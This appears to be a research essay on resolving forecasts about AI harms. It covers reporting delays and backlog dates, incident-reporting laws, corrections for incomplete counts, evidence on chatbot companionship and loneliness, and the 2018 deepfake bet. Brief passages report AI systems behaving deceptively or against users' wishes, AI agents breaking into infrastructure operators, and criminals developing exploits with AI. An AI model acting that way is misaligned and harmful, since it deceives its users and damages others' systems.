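Fewer than a quarter of the dates came from someone directly observing an attack. Another problem is that 1,041 of the 3,756 dates (28%) fell on days when a catalogue listed a backlog of flaws or the researchers' database imported one. The US government's catalogue listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, the day it opened, and the database recorded 2,523 entries from another catalogue on 19 June 2026. If a flaw's only date is one of these days, it shows when the flaw was listed or imported, and the attack may have begun years earlier.

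An accurate listing date shows that the attack happened on or before that date. Suppose a question asks whether attackers will exploit a certain flaw before 1 October 2021. A listing in September is enough for a Yes, but a listing on 3 November doesn't justify a No, because the attack could have happened before October.

With the backlog days removed, the median delay from disclosure to exploitation evidence was still 298 days among flaws whose evidence came after disclosure. That delay includes the time each catalogue took to list the flaw, so it doesn't measure how quickly attackers acted.

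Other errors made attackers look faster than they were. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. Correcting this cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. One catalogue had also filled in 375 missing listing dates with each flaw's publication date. Treating these as real listing dates would have more than doubled the final number of flaws exploited before disclosure, from 69 to 157. The researchers could find these errors because they had kept the source of every date, and a judge of AI incidents could also record where each date came from.

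### Legal deadlines for reporting

Laws can shorten the delay by setting a deadline for companies to report. Three laws set specific deadlines for serious AI incidents:

| Law | Deadline | When the clock starts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident | Original start date 2 August 2026, with a later proposal to postpone high-risk duties |
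| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident, or the imminent risk | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe that one has happened | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

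The European start date is the least certain. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028, so a particular company may have to start reporting later than the original date. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it gives no number of days.

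All three deadlines in the table run from when a company knows about an incident, so they don't limit how long it takes to find out. If a 15-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach and started on 12 August, a report could have met it as late as 27 August, 69 days after the breach. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August, 57 days after the breach. Both dates are earlier than the actual one, 10 September.

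The breach might not have qualified anyway. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Californian and New York laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. Neither law requires the reports to be public. California's emergency services office is to publish anonymous annual summaries from 2027, but these may be too vague to settle a question about a particular attack.

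California's rules for testing self-driving cars are more useful to a judge. A company must report any collision within ten days after it happens, and the state publishes the reports. This deadline is practical because a company usually knows at once that its car has hit something. It would be harder to apply to an AI agent that breaks into a computer system without anyone noticing.

### Correcting a recent count

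Reporting delays usually make the most recent period in a database look quieter than it was. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) warns that this gives a false impression that cyber incidents are declining, and that the delays vary by industry.

Vumetric's *Data breach numbers may not actually be declining* (2022) reports that analysts had counted 3,932 data breaches for 2020 when they published that year's report. They expected late reports to raise the count by 5% to 10% over the next year, but it grew by 11.8%, to about 4,400. The first count for 2021 then seemed to show a 5% fall. If the analysts measured that fall against the updated 2020 figure, the first count for 2021 was about 6% higher than the first count for 2020.

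A judge can correct for this if earlier periods show how much a count usually grows. In this invented example, each row is a cohort count that follows the harms that happened in one quarter. Figures marked "about" are estimates.

| Quarter of the harm | Known at the end of the quarter | Known one quarter later | Known two quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 40 | 60 | 64 |
| April to June | 48 | 72 | about 77 |
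| July to September | 50 | about 75 | about 80 |

The first quarter's count grew by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5, and then by a factor of 64/60, or about 1.07. If the newest quarter grows in the same way, its final count will be

50 × (60/40) × (64/60) = 80

At the end of September, the corrected counts are 64, 77 and 80, so the number of harms has probably risen or stayed level. The raw counts are 64, 72 and 50, which looks like a sharp fall. Insurers use the same correction method, called the chain ladder, to estimate claims that customers haven't made yet.

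Even if the growth factors are exactly right and the cases are independent, chance alone gives the estimate of 80 a 95% range of roughly 66 to 94. In practice, the factors are uncertain too, so a judge should estimate them from several earlier quarters. The example also assumes that no more cases emerge after two quarters.

The less complete a count is, the more correcting it magnifies any error. Abraham and colleagues multiplied their most recent monthly count of deepfakes by up to five. At a factor of five, one extra news story adds five incidents to the estimate. That factor also seems high for harms with a median delay of one day, since more than half should come to light almost immediately.

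### When the correction fails

The method assumes that new cases come to light at the same pace as old ones, which may not hold if reporting rules change. In the example, 40 of the 64 cases (62.5%) were known by the end of the first quarter. If a new legal deadline raised that share to 90%, a first-quarter count of 50 would grow to only about 56, well below the estimate of 80.

Changes in a database's rules can have a similar effect. Under Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide, editors may record both a whole campaign and an individual event within it if each is useful in its own right. If editors start doing this more often, the count could rise even if the amount of harm does not.

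Media attention can push a count in the wrong direction. In October 2023, the self-driving car company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian. Abraham and colleagues found that Cruise's collisions in California's mandatory records fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. The AI Incident Database did not show this fall. It recorded slightly more self-driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the rise was not statistically significant.

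Backlog imports inflate the estimate of recent harms if a database dates old harms by when they were entered. Suppose that 20 of the newest quarter's 50 cases are harms from earlier years that an editor has just added. The correct estimate for the quarter is then 30 × 1.6, or 48, but the usual calculation gives 50 × 1.6, or 80, because it includes the imported cases and scales them up as if they were recent.

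The method also can't estimate harms that nobody ever reports. Its growth factors come only from recorded cases, so 80 is a forecast of the final recorded count. If only half of all harms are ever reported, the true number is about 160, and a reader couldn't tell that from the table.

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where researchers can check how much is missing from incident databases. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with California's mandatory collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state had zero to 22 collisions. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months. Some of this difference is expected, because many collisions are too minor for the news and the database also covers other places.

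The correlation between the two records was 0.12. Moving the database's counts back by two months, the shift that improved the match most, raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Since correcting for delay did not make the records match, most of the difference must come from what journalists choose to cover, and waiting longer wouldn't remove it.

For other harms, a judge can look for cases outside the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts in which people shared transcripts of AI systems behaving deceptively or against their users' wishes. Among more than 183,000 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Such a search can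 find a case within minutes of someone posting it, but it misses behaviour that users don't notice or don't share.

A judge with two separate lists can also use their overlap to estimate how many cases are on neither. If one list has 100 cases, another has 80, and 40 appear on both, the second list contains 40% of the first list's cases. If it contains the same share of all cases, its 80 cases imply a total of 200, of which 60 are on neither list. This works only if a case's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely heavily on the news, so they tend to include the same cases, and the estimate would be too low.

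## Social harms that build up over years

Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops gradually and has no specific date, unlike a break-in, which happens on a particular day even if nobody reports it for months. Someone who talks every evening to an AI companion, a chatbot used for friendship or emotional support, may come to rely on it over a year without anyone being able to say when the habit became harmful. Similarly, a writer who lets AI draft everything slowly loses skill at drafting, and people who see many fake videos slowly lose trust in real ones.

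A judge can date a harm that builds up over years by choosing a measure and a threshold, but the threshold then determines the date. Suppose average loneliness among a chatbot's users starts at 2.2 on a four-point scale and rises by 0.1 a year. It will reach 2.5 after three years and 2.7 after five, so a prediction that it will reach 2.5 within four years comes true, while a prediction that it will reach 2.7 in that time fails.

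Growing adoption can hide a slow harm. Suppose 1 million people start using a companion app at the beginning of year one, and another 2 million, 4 million and 8 million join at the beginning of the next three years. Suppose also that 5% of users become seriously dependent after three years of use. When the last group joins, the app has 15 million users, but only the first million have used it for three years. About 50,000 people are dependent, or 0.3% of users. That number will eventually reach 750,000, even if nobody else joins.

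These harms show up only as a change from a baseline, so someone has to measure that baseline before people start using AI. If dependence rises from 1.0 to 1.4 in the first month and to 1.6 by the end of a year, a study that starts after a month will find only a third of the increase. People who have never used AI are also getting harder to find. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gives the figure for young Americans.

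To measure skill loss, judges need a different kind of baseline, a test that people take without AI. People's work with AI may improve while their unaided ability declines, so a judge who looks only at the finished work would miss the decline. Loss of trust is even harder to measure because fake videos can affect people who never use AI, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison.

### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

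Most of the experimental evidence on AI companionship covers about a month. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), earlier studies that assigned people to talk to a chatbot lasted three to five weeks.

In one of them, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. The table shows some of the differences at the end of the study, adjusted for each person's starting score and daily time with the chatbot. Negative numbers are better.

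| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between the assigned groups are small. The largest is −0.11 on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, where scores had a standard deviation of 0.73. These differences may also make the voice versions look less harmful than they were, because people with a voice chatbot spent longer on it, and the adjustment for time excludes any harm that came from the extra use.

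Critics of AI companions would point to the last row. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialized less (−0.05). But participants chose how long to talk, and feeling lonely that month could have led them to talk more.

The trial can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used one. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less (−0.02 for both), but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain these changes. The Replika trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* did include a group without AI, so this limitation is avoidable.

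Fang and colleagues also took their baseline late for emotional dependence, the outcome that matters most here. They first measured it after a week of use, when it averaged 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. Nearly half of the participants had been using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week before the trial, so the baseline includes any dependence they had already developed.

A four-week trial can compare chatbot designs under light use, which averaged 5.3 minutes a day here, but it provides little evidence about someone who spends two hours a day with a companion for three years. A trial of this size also can't rule out rare harms. Even if none of the 981 participants had come to serious harm, the true four-week rate could have been as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/981), or about 30,000 people among ten million users.

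### Loneliness and AI friends

Surveys can reach many more people, including heavy users. In November 2026, Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explains the link.

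A difference like this could arise even if AI companions had no effect. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones turn to an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the others. Then 100 lonely people and 200 others have AI companions. A third of those with an AI companion are lonely, compared with a seventh of those without one.

Following the same people over time should help to show which came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and shared more about themselves. This is some evidence that attachment builds up with use.

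The evidence that chatbot use lowers well-being is weaker. How much people used the chatbots at the start had no significant direct association with their well-being a year later. Zhang and colleagues did find a small indirect association (−0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations), because early use predicted later use, which was associated with lower well-being. But they measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, so the association between those two has the same problem as Gallup's result. A bad year could have both lowered someone's well-being and led them to use the chatbot.

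The baseline was late here too. Everyone had used Character.AI for more than a month before the first survey, and half had used it for more than a year. People with lower well-being at the start were also more likely to return for the second survey. Comparing the first average for all 1,182 people with the later average for the 439 who returned would therefore suggest a decline in well-being even if nobody had changed. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but they can't rule out others.

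### Two weeks without AI

Experimenters can avoid the shortage of non-users by asking existing users to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

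Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. People in that group also reported seeing others in person more often (+0.18), with no significant change in working time. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the fall did not vary with how many minutes a day they used it. This fits a harm that accumulates over years, though people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group reported feeling more competent than the one-day group (+0.18), a difference that had not been significant when the experiment ended. A study without this follow-up would have missed the difference. This is only indirect evidence about skill loss, because the questionnaire measured how competent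 people felt rather than their skills.

These results are better evidence about AI use than a correlation, but a short break can reveal only harms that reverse quickly. If someone's writing has deteriorated over three years, two weeks without AI probably won't restore it. The most dependent users may also be missing, since everyone who took part was willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, which could have made the groups less comparable.

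### How long medicines took

Researchers have measured delays over a much longer period for medicines. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on a drug's label) or an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of the delays were between 2.5 and 6.0 years.

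Those figures show roughly what a judge would have found by checking every drug at the same age:

| Time since approval | Drugs with a safety event so far | Share of all 222 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | About 18 | 8% |
| 4.2 years | About 36 | 16% |
| 6.0 years | About 53 | 24% |
| End of follow-up (median 11.7 years) | 71 | 32% |

After two and a half years, three quarters of the drugs that eventually had a safety event had not yet had one. The true delays are probably a little longer, because the newest drugs had been on the market for only about six years when the study ended.

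Regulators had already reviewed trials of all these drugs. According to the medical news site MDedge, most of the main trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Fang and colleagues' trial was about as large but lasted only four weeks.

The 4.2 years is the time until a regulator acted, so it includes the time needed to notice and investigate a problem. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports some of these steps separately. Among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first report of an adverse reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal. Reports came faster for newer drugs, but some of that trend must be surprisingly-early bias, since a recently launched drug could be on the list only if regulators had already withdrawn it.

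The delay also depends on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), at a median of only 2.2 years. But 33 of the drugs had new entries under "warnings and precautions", a milder step that Downing and colleagues did not count. At most 12 of the 52 (23%) had an event that they would have counted. Someone judging predictions about AI companions would also have to choose whether to count every new warning in an app or only a forced withdrawal.

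AI differs from drugs in several ways that weaken the comparison. A company can change a chatbot's personality overnight, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades. Doctors prescribe drugs in known doses and keep records, while chatbot users choose how much to use and what to talk about. A drug acts mainly on the person who takes it, but an AI companion can also affect the friends its user stops seeing. No regulator reviews chatbots worldwide as the FDA reviews American drugs, so a similar count for AI could stay low because nobody was responsible for issuing warnings.

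The drug figures show that a product can pass a short trial and still have a safety problem that takes years to emerge, even when a regulator is looking for one. They do not imply that AI harms take 4.2 years to appear, or that a third of chatbots will turn out to be harmful.

### Why more years may not settle the cause

Very long observation makes it harder to identify what caused a harm, because other things change in the meantime. If loneliness rises over ten years, AI companions may be responsible, but so may housing costs, a pandemic or changes in how people work. The product also changes. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had altered its models or rules between their two surveys, so they may have studied what were effectively two different products.

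The users change as well, and many drop out of the study. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their sample after a year, mainly because many participants had left the recruitment platform. At that rate, about 60 of the original 1,182 participants would remain after three years. The researchers found a correlation of −0.17 between intensive chatbot use and time spent with other people. In a sample of 60, a correlation of that size would be indistinguishable from chance.

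The dispute over social media and adolescent mental health shows how long this kind of uncertainty can last. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026*, a chapter in the 2019 edition used American evidence to attribute falling happiness among the young to digital media. Seven years later, the editors were still asking whether the timing and type of social media use could explain why youth happiness varied so much between countries.

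The relationship between internet use and life satisfaction seems to depend on what people do online. The World Happiness Report associates communication, news, learning and creating content with higher life satisfaction, and social media, gaming and browsing for fun with lower life satisfaction. Very heavy use of any kind is associated with lower satisfaction, especially among girls. In Latin America, platforms designed for social connection are associated with greater happiness, while those that choose content by algorithm tend to be associated with less happiness when used heavily. A single judgment about "social media" would average these platforms together, just as one about "chatbots" could average homework help with simulated romance.

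Even the trend needs checking, because people may answer questions about their well-being differently online than to an interviewer. The economist Blanchflower reports strong evidence since 2020 of low youth well-being in every country he examined, regardless of how researchers collected the data. That supports the claim that young people are struggling but doesn't identify the cause.

Experiments can test for causation, and Zhao and colleagues note that people who gave up social media in earlier trials reported more offline social activity and better well-being. But a trial that takes one teenager off a platform leaves the teenager's friends on it. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre, internet use is good for well-being when few of a person's peers use social media and increasingly harmful as more of them do. If that effect is causal, a person who quits while their peers stay may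 not undo the harm, and people who never joined may be harmed too. A comparison of users with non-users would then underestimate the total harm.

AI companions could work the same way, since a person who confides in a chatbot is less available to friends. Researchers could test this by introducing or withholding a companion for whole schools instead of individual pupils. They would need to do so before pupils in nearly every school had companions.

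The objection to long observation is a good reason to doubt a causal claim based only on national trends. It doesn't justify relying on a short trial, because even a well-controlled four-week study will miss a slow harm. A long study with a comparison group is more informative than national trends or a short trial, if the groups stay comparable.

### Early indicators

A judge who can't wait for the final harm may look for a substitute that can be measured earlier. Medical researchers call this a surrogate, such as using cholesterol level as a surrogate for heart attacks.

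It isn't enough for the indicator to be correlated with the harm. It also has to capture the whole effect of the exposure, a condition that statisticians call the Prentice criterion:

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Here Z is exposure to the AI system, S is the indicator and Y is the final harm. The equation means that once a judge knows someone's indicator, knowing whether they used the system doesn't help predict the harm. Exposure must also affect the indicator, and the indicator must predict the harm.

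Time spent with a chatbot may be a poor indicator of social harm, though it is convenient because companies record it automatically. Fang and colleagues found that heavier users were lonelier, but if this is because lonely people talk to chatbots more, an app that limited them to ten minutes a day would reduce usage without making anyone less lonely. Zhao and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day benefited no more from giving it up than lighter users did.

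Mood is another weak candidate. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with the user with AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions. After a month there was no discernible difference in emotional or social health. A judge relying on mood would have reported a benefit that the measures taken after a month didn't show. The month was also too short to rule out later harm, and people remained attached to the AI even as they enjoyed it less.

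Time spent with other people looks more promising. It rose when Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up AI, and it was lower among Zhang and colleagues' most engaged users. In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, reduced in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the link between intensive chatbot use and lower well-being, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. The path through in-person contact is about −0.17 × 0.15, or −0.025, while the remaining direct association is −0.06. The direct association was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that it is zero.

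In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, time spent socializing accounted for a similar proportion, about a quarter of the overall effect on loneliness (−0.025). Satisfaction with social contact accounted for more (−0.054), though the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. A fall in time with friends is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but steady contact would not show that a companion app was safe.

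Medicine also gives some idea of the risk of relying on surrogates. The FDA's accelerated approvals often rest on them, and Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved this way had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events. The surrogates may not be the cause, because such drugs usually treat serious diseases. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* also notes that faster approvals can rest on fewer and shorter trials.

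Testing an indicator takes time too. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* examines drugs that the FDA approved on the strength of surrogates and compares the original results with those of later trials. It excludes drugs approved after 2012 because too little time had passed for the later trials to finish. Testing an early indicator of how five years with an AI companion affects people will likewise require five years of data, and the test may have to be repeated if the companions have changed by then.

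## Predictions of AI misuse that missed their deadline

When a prediction of AI misuse misses its deadline, the forecaster may have been wrong about the date, the event itself, or how much the event would matter. Two warnings from 2018, a bet about political deepfakes and a long report on malicious uses of AI, show how hard it is to tell these errors apart.

### The deepfake wager

In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018) quotes the terms from WIRED magazine. The video had to be made with machine-learning software, show someone doing or saying something they never did or said, and receive more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it.

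Tim Hwang, who directed an initiative on AI ethics and governance at Harvard and MIT, arranged the wager and doubted that such a video would appear. According to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), the "yes" side stood to win Manhattan cocktails and the "no" side tiki drinks. Deepfakes had become notorious only about six months earlier, when someone using that name began putting celebrities' faces on porn actors in December 2017, but Hwang was already asking, "why haven't we seen it yet?"

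Hwang's side appears to have won. He wrote in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* on 13 December 2018 that deepfakes had not appeared in the US midterms. The bet covered campaigns everywhere, but nobody seems to have produced a qualifying video from another country. Hwang also bet that deepfakes would make no significant appearance in the 2020 elections, and added that they "may never pose a significant threat".

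Hwang's reasons don't support "not by December" and "never" equally. He argued that propagandists want to spread the most disinformation for the least money, and that a Photoshop job was cheaper than machine learning. That is a good explanation of a quiet 2018, but Hwang also expected the cost of deepfakes to fall, so by the same argument, they should become more common later. His case for "never" was that detection was improving too, fact-checkers could still question witnesses, and publicity had put people on guard.

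The terms also left no way to count a fake that fooled everyone, because it would never be debunked. A fake that spread in December 2018 and was exposed in February 2019 would have met them only after the two sides had settled.

### Later cases under the 2018 terms

Several later incidents resemble what Crootof predicted. The table tests them against her original terms, leaving out only the deadline.

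| Case | AI-generated video? | Election campaign? | More than 2 million views before debunking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurred Nancy Pelosi video, 2019 | No, a simple edit | No | More than 3 million views in all |
| Manoj Tiwari videos, Delhi, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Volodymyr Zelensky "surrender" video, 2022 | Yes | No, a war | Unclear |
| Joe Biden robocall, New Hampshire, 2024 | No, audio only | Yes | Not applicable |
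| Attack ads in the US midterms, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably enough views, but "debunked" is hard to apply |

The Pelosi video is the easiest to misjudge because Valley News reported its 3 million views in an article about deepfakes. The video's maker had only distorted real footage of Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so it supports Hwang's point that crude methods were good enough.

The Tiwari videos come closer to meeting the prediction's terms. Tiwari led the BJP, India's governing party, in Delhi. According to SPRF (2024), an Indian research group, voters saw him criticise the city's chief minister in several languages, and it emerged only later that the footage was a deepfake. Whether this meets the terms depends on how many people had watched by then and whether the videos disrupted the campaign.

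*Real-World Application*, a teaching page on political deepfakes, lists among its cases a video in which Ukraine's President Zelensky seemed to tell his people to surrender. The video had nothing to do with an election.

The strongest candidates are from 2026. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes a lifelike video of a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports more than 200 such ads. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) takes its total from the New York Times, which found that Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80% of the ads.

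At a deliberately high price of $100 per thousand views, $137 million buys 1.37 billion views, an average of nearly 7 million for each of 200 ads. The spending and ad totals may not cover exactly the same ads, but at least one ad very probably passed 2 million views.

It is less clear that any did so "before being debunked". An ad labeled as AI-made was arguably debunked from the first view, and Crootof's terms seem to have been written for hoaxes rather than ads that name their sponsor. A judge could reasonably rule either way on the 2026 ads, but the result of the bet would be the same because they came almost eight years too late.

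### A report with two horizons

Crootof had also co-written *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published four months before the bet, and Hwang had attended the workshop that led to it. The report considered only AI technologies that already existed or were "plausible in the next 5 years". That limit applies to the technology, not to the harm. Criminals might take several more years to adopt a technique that became possible in year five.

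Other accounts gave different horizons. In *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, its press release for the report, the University of Cambridge quoted one of the authors on "the next five to ten years" and also referred to the coming decade. Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* repeated the range of five to ten years. In 2019 another of the authors, writing in CSER's *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence* (2019), described the report as covering misuse "over the next five years". (CSER is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.)

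A five-year window closed in February 2023, whereas a ten-year window stays open until February 2028. The longer horizon was in the original publicity, so nobody added it later to rescue a failed forecast. Here is how four of the report's scenarios had turned out by the end of the shorter window and by late 2026:

| Scenario | By February 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals imitate people with synthetic speech or video | Yes | Yes |
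| Realistic fake videos show state leaders making inflammatory remarks | Arguably, with the Zelensky video | Yes |
| Attackers use AI to find software flaws and write code to exploit them | No confirmed criminal case | Yes, on a small scale |
| A cleaning robot recognises a minister and detonates a hidden bomb | No known case | No known case |

The first scenario came true quickly. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reported in 2020 that the first publicly documented cases of deepfake fraud and extortion had appeared in recent months, though it still rated the financial threat as low.

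The choice of window matters most for the third scenario. In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. This was three years and three months after the five-year window closed but 21 months before the end of the ten-year one, so the warning missed its deadline only under the shorter window.

The result also depends on how much of the scenario has to come true. Brundage and colleagues illustrated their prediction with a story about ransomware called WannaLaugh, in which organised criminals use AI to find dozens of new exploits and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data. The technique has since appeared, but no epidemic like this has happened, and the exploit that Google reported may never have had a victim.

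The fourth scenario is a detailed story that shouldn't be scored as a forecast. Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", since some might not be technically possible within five years, or might not happen even if they were possible. They also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. A judge can record what happened but shouldn't treat three out of four as a score, particularly since a different choice of four scenarios would give a different result.

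The early 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues cites one prediction with a firm date. In a survey of people at the Black Hat security conference, 62% believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case, but they warned that investigators may struggle to tell an AI-assisted attack from human work or simple automation. If so, resolving the prediction as No after 12 months would have been weak evidence that no such attack had occurred.

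Sceptics made dated forecasts too. Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the security company High-Tech Bridge, told Gizmodo that he saw no substantial risk from AI in the digital world for "the next five years at least". That forecast held up fairly well until February 2023, although the fraud cases count somewhat against it. It was easier to check than OpenAI's later statement that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of its text generator GPT-2 "so far", because it had a date. But Gizmodo also reported that Kolochenko expected business as usual over the next decade. That longer forecast looks much weaker, because criminals have built exploits with AI and AI agents have broken into Swiss infrastructure operators. Whether Kolochenko looks right depends on which of his horizons the judge uses, and the same is true of the people he criticised.

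### Wrong about the date, the event or the importance

If the 2018 scenario is read as a five-year forecast, the AI-developed exploit is the clearest case of a prediction that got the date wrong. The predicted kind of event happened, and a judge can measure how late it was. Before May 2026, nobody could have confidently called the event late, because they couldn't yet tell whether it would happen at all.

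A prediction is wrong about the event when the danger takes a different form from the one predicted. Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, a reply to Hwang and other sceptics, argues that deepfakes were already doing serious harm, but mostly to women and mostly out of public view. It cites a count by the company Deeptrace Labs of about 15,000 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were sexual, and 99% of the sexual ones used women's faces.

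In April 2018, a fake sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub reached more than half of India's mobile phones within 48 hours, according to Stanford CIS. She received death and rape threats and stopped writing for months. Even if that estimate is much too high, the video must have easily passed 2 million views. It would still not have met Crootof's terms for the bet, because Ayyub was not part of an election campaign and the video appeared before the bet began. The bet fairly tested one prediction about deepfakes, but it was a poor measure of the harm they did in 2018.

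A prediction can come true on time and still be wrong about how much the event matters. If Crootof had set her deadline at the end of 2026 and a judge had accepted one of the midterm ads, she would have won, even though the ad might not have changed a single vote. The figure of two million views measures only reach. In late October, Dale Leal described the electoral and social impact of the ads as "yet to be seen", and researchers will need time to estimate it.

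The same distinction applies to Hwang. He was right about 2018, but his claim that deepfakes might never matter is about importance, and one quiet year can't settle it. In a 2020 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he expected crude deepfakes to become easier to misuse, but concluded that tailored ones made by sophisticated actors would be the greater threat over time.

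### How much a quiet period supports "never"

Suppose that in June 2018 someone gave equal odds to two views. On one, the event Crootof predicted would never happen. On the other, it would happen eventually, with a constant hazard rate and a median wait of five years. The second view gives a chance of 2^(−t/5) that t years will pass without the event, while "never" makes a quiet period certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "never" after t quiet years is

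0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 2^(−t/5))

After six months, 2^(−0.1) is 0.933, so the probability of "never" has risen only from 50% to about 52%. After ten years it is 80%. The table also includes a version with the same median wait but a rising hazard (Weibull shape 2), which may suit a technology that keeps getting cheaper.

| Quiet time | "Never", constant hazard | "Never", rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 52% | 50% |
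| 2 years | 57% | 53% |
| 5 years | 67% | 67% |
| 10 years | 80% | 94% |

If the hazard rises over time, the first few years without a qualifying case provide almost no evidence, but a decade without one provides more. By December 2026, eight and a half years after the bet, the constant-hazard figure would be about 76% if nothing had qualified. If the judge accepts one of the midterm ads as a qualifying case, the figure drops to zero.

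The calculation assumes that a qualifying fake would be exposed. If half of such fakes are never debunked, ten years without a known case raise the probability of "never" to only about 62%.

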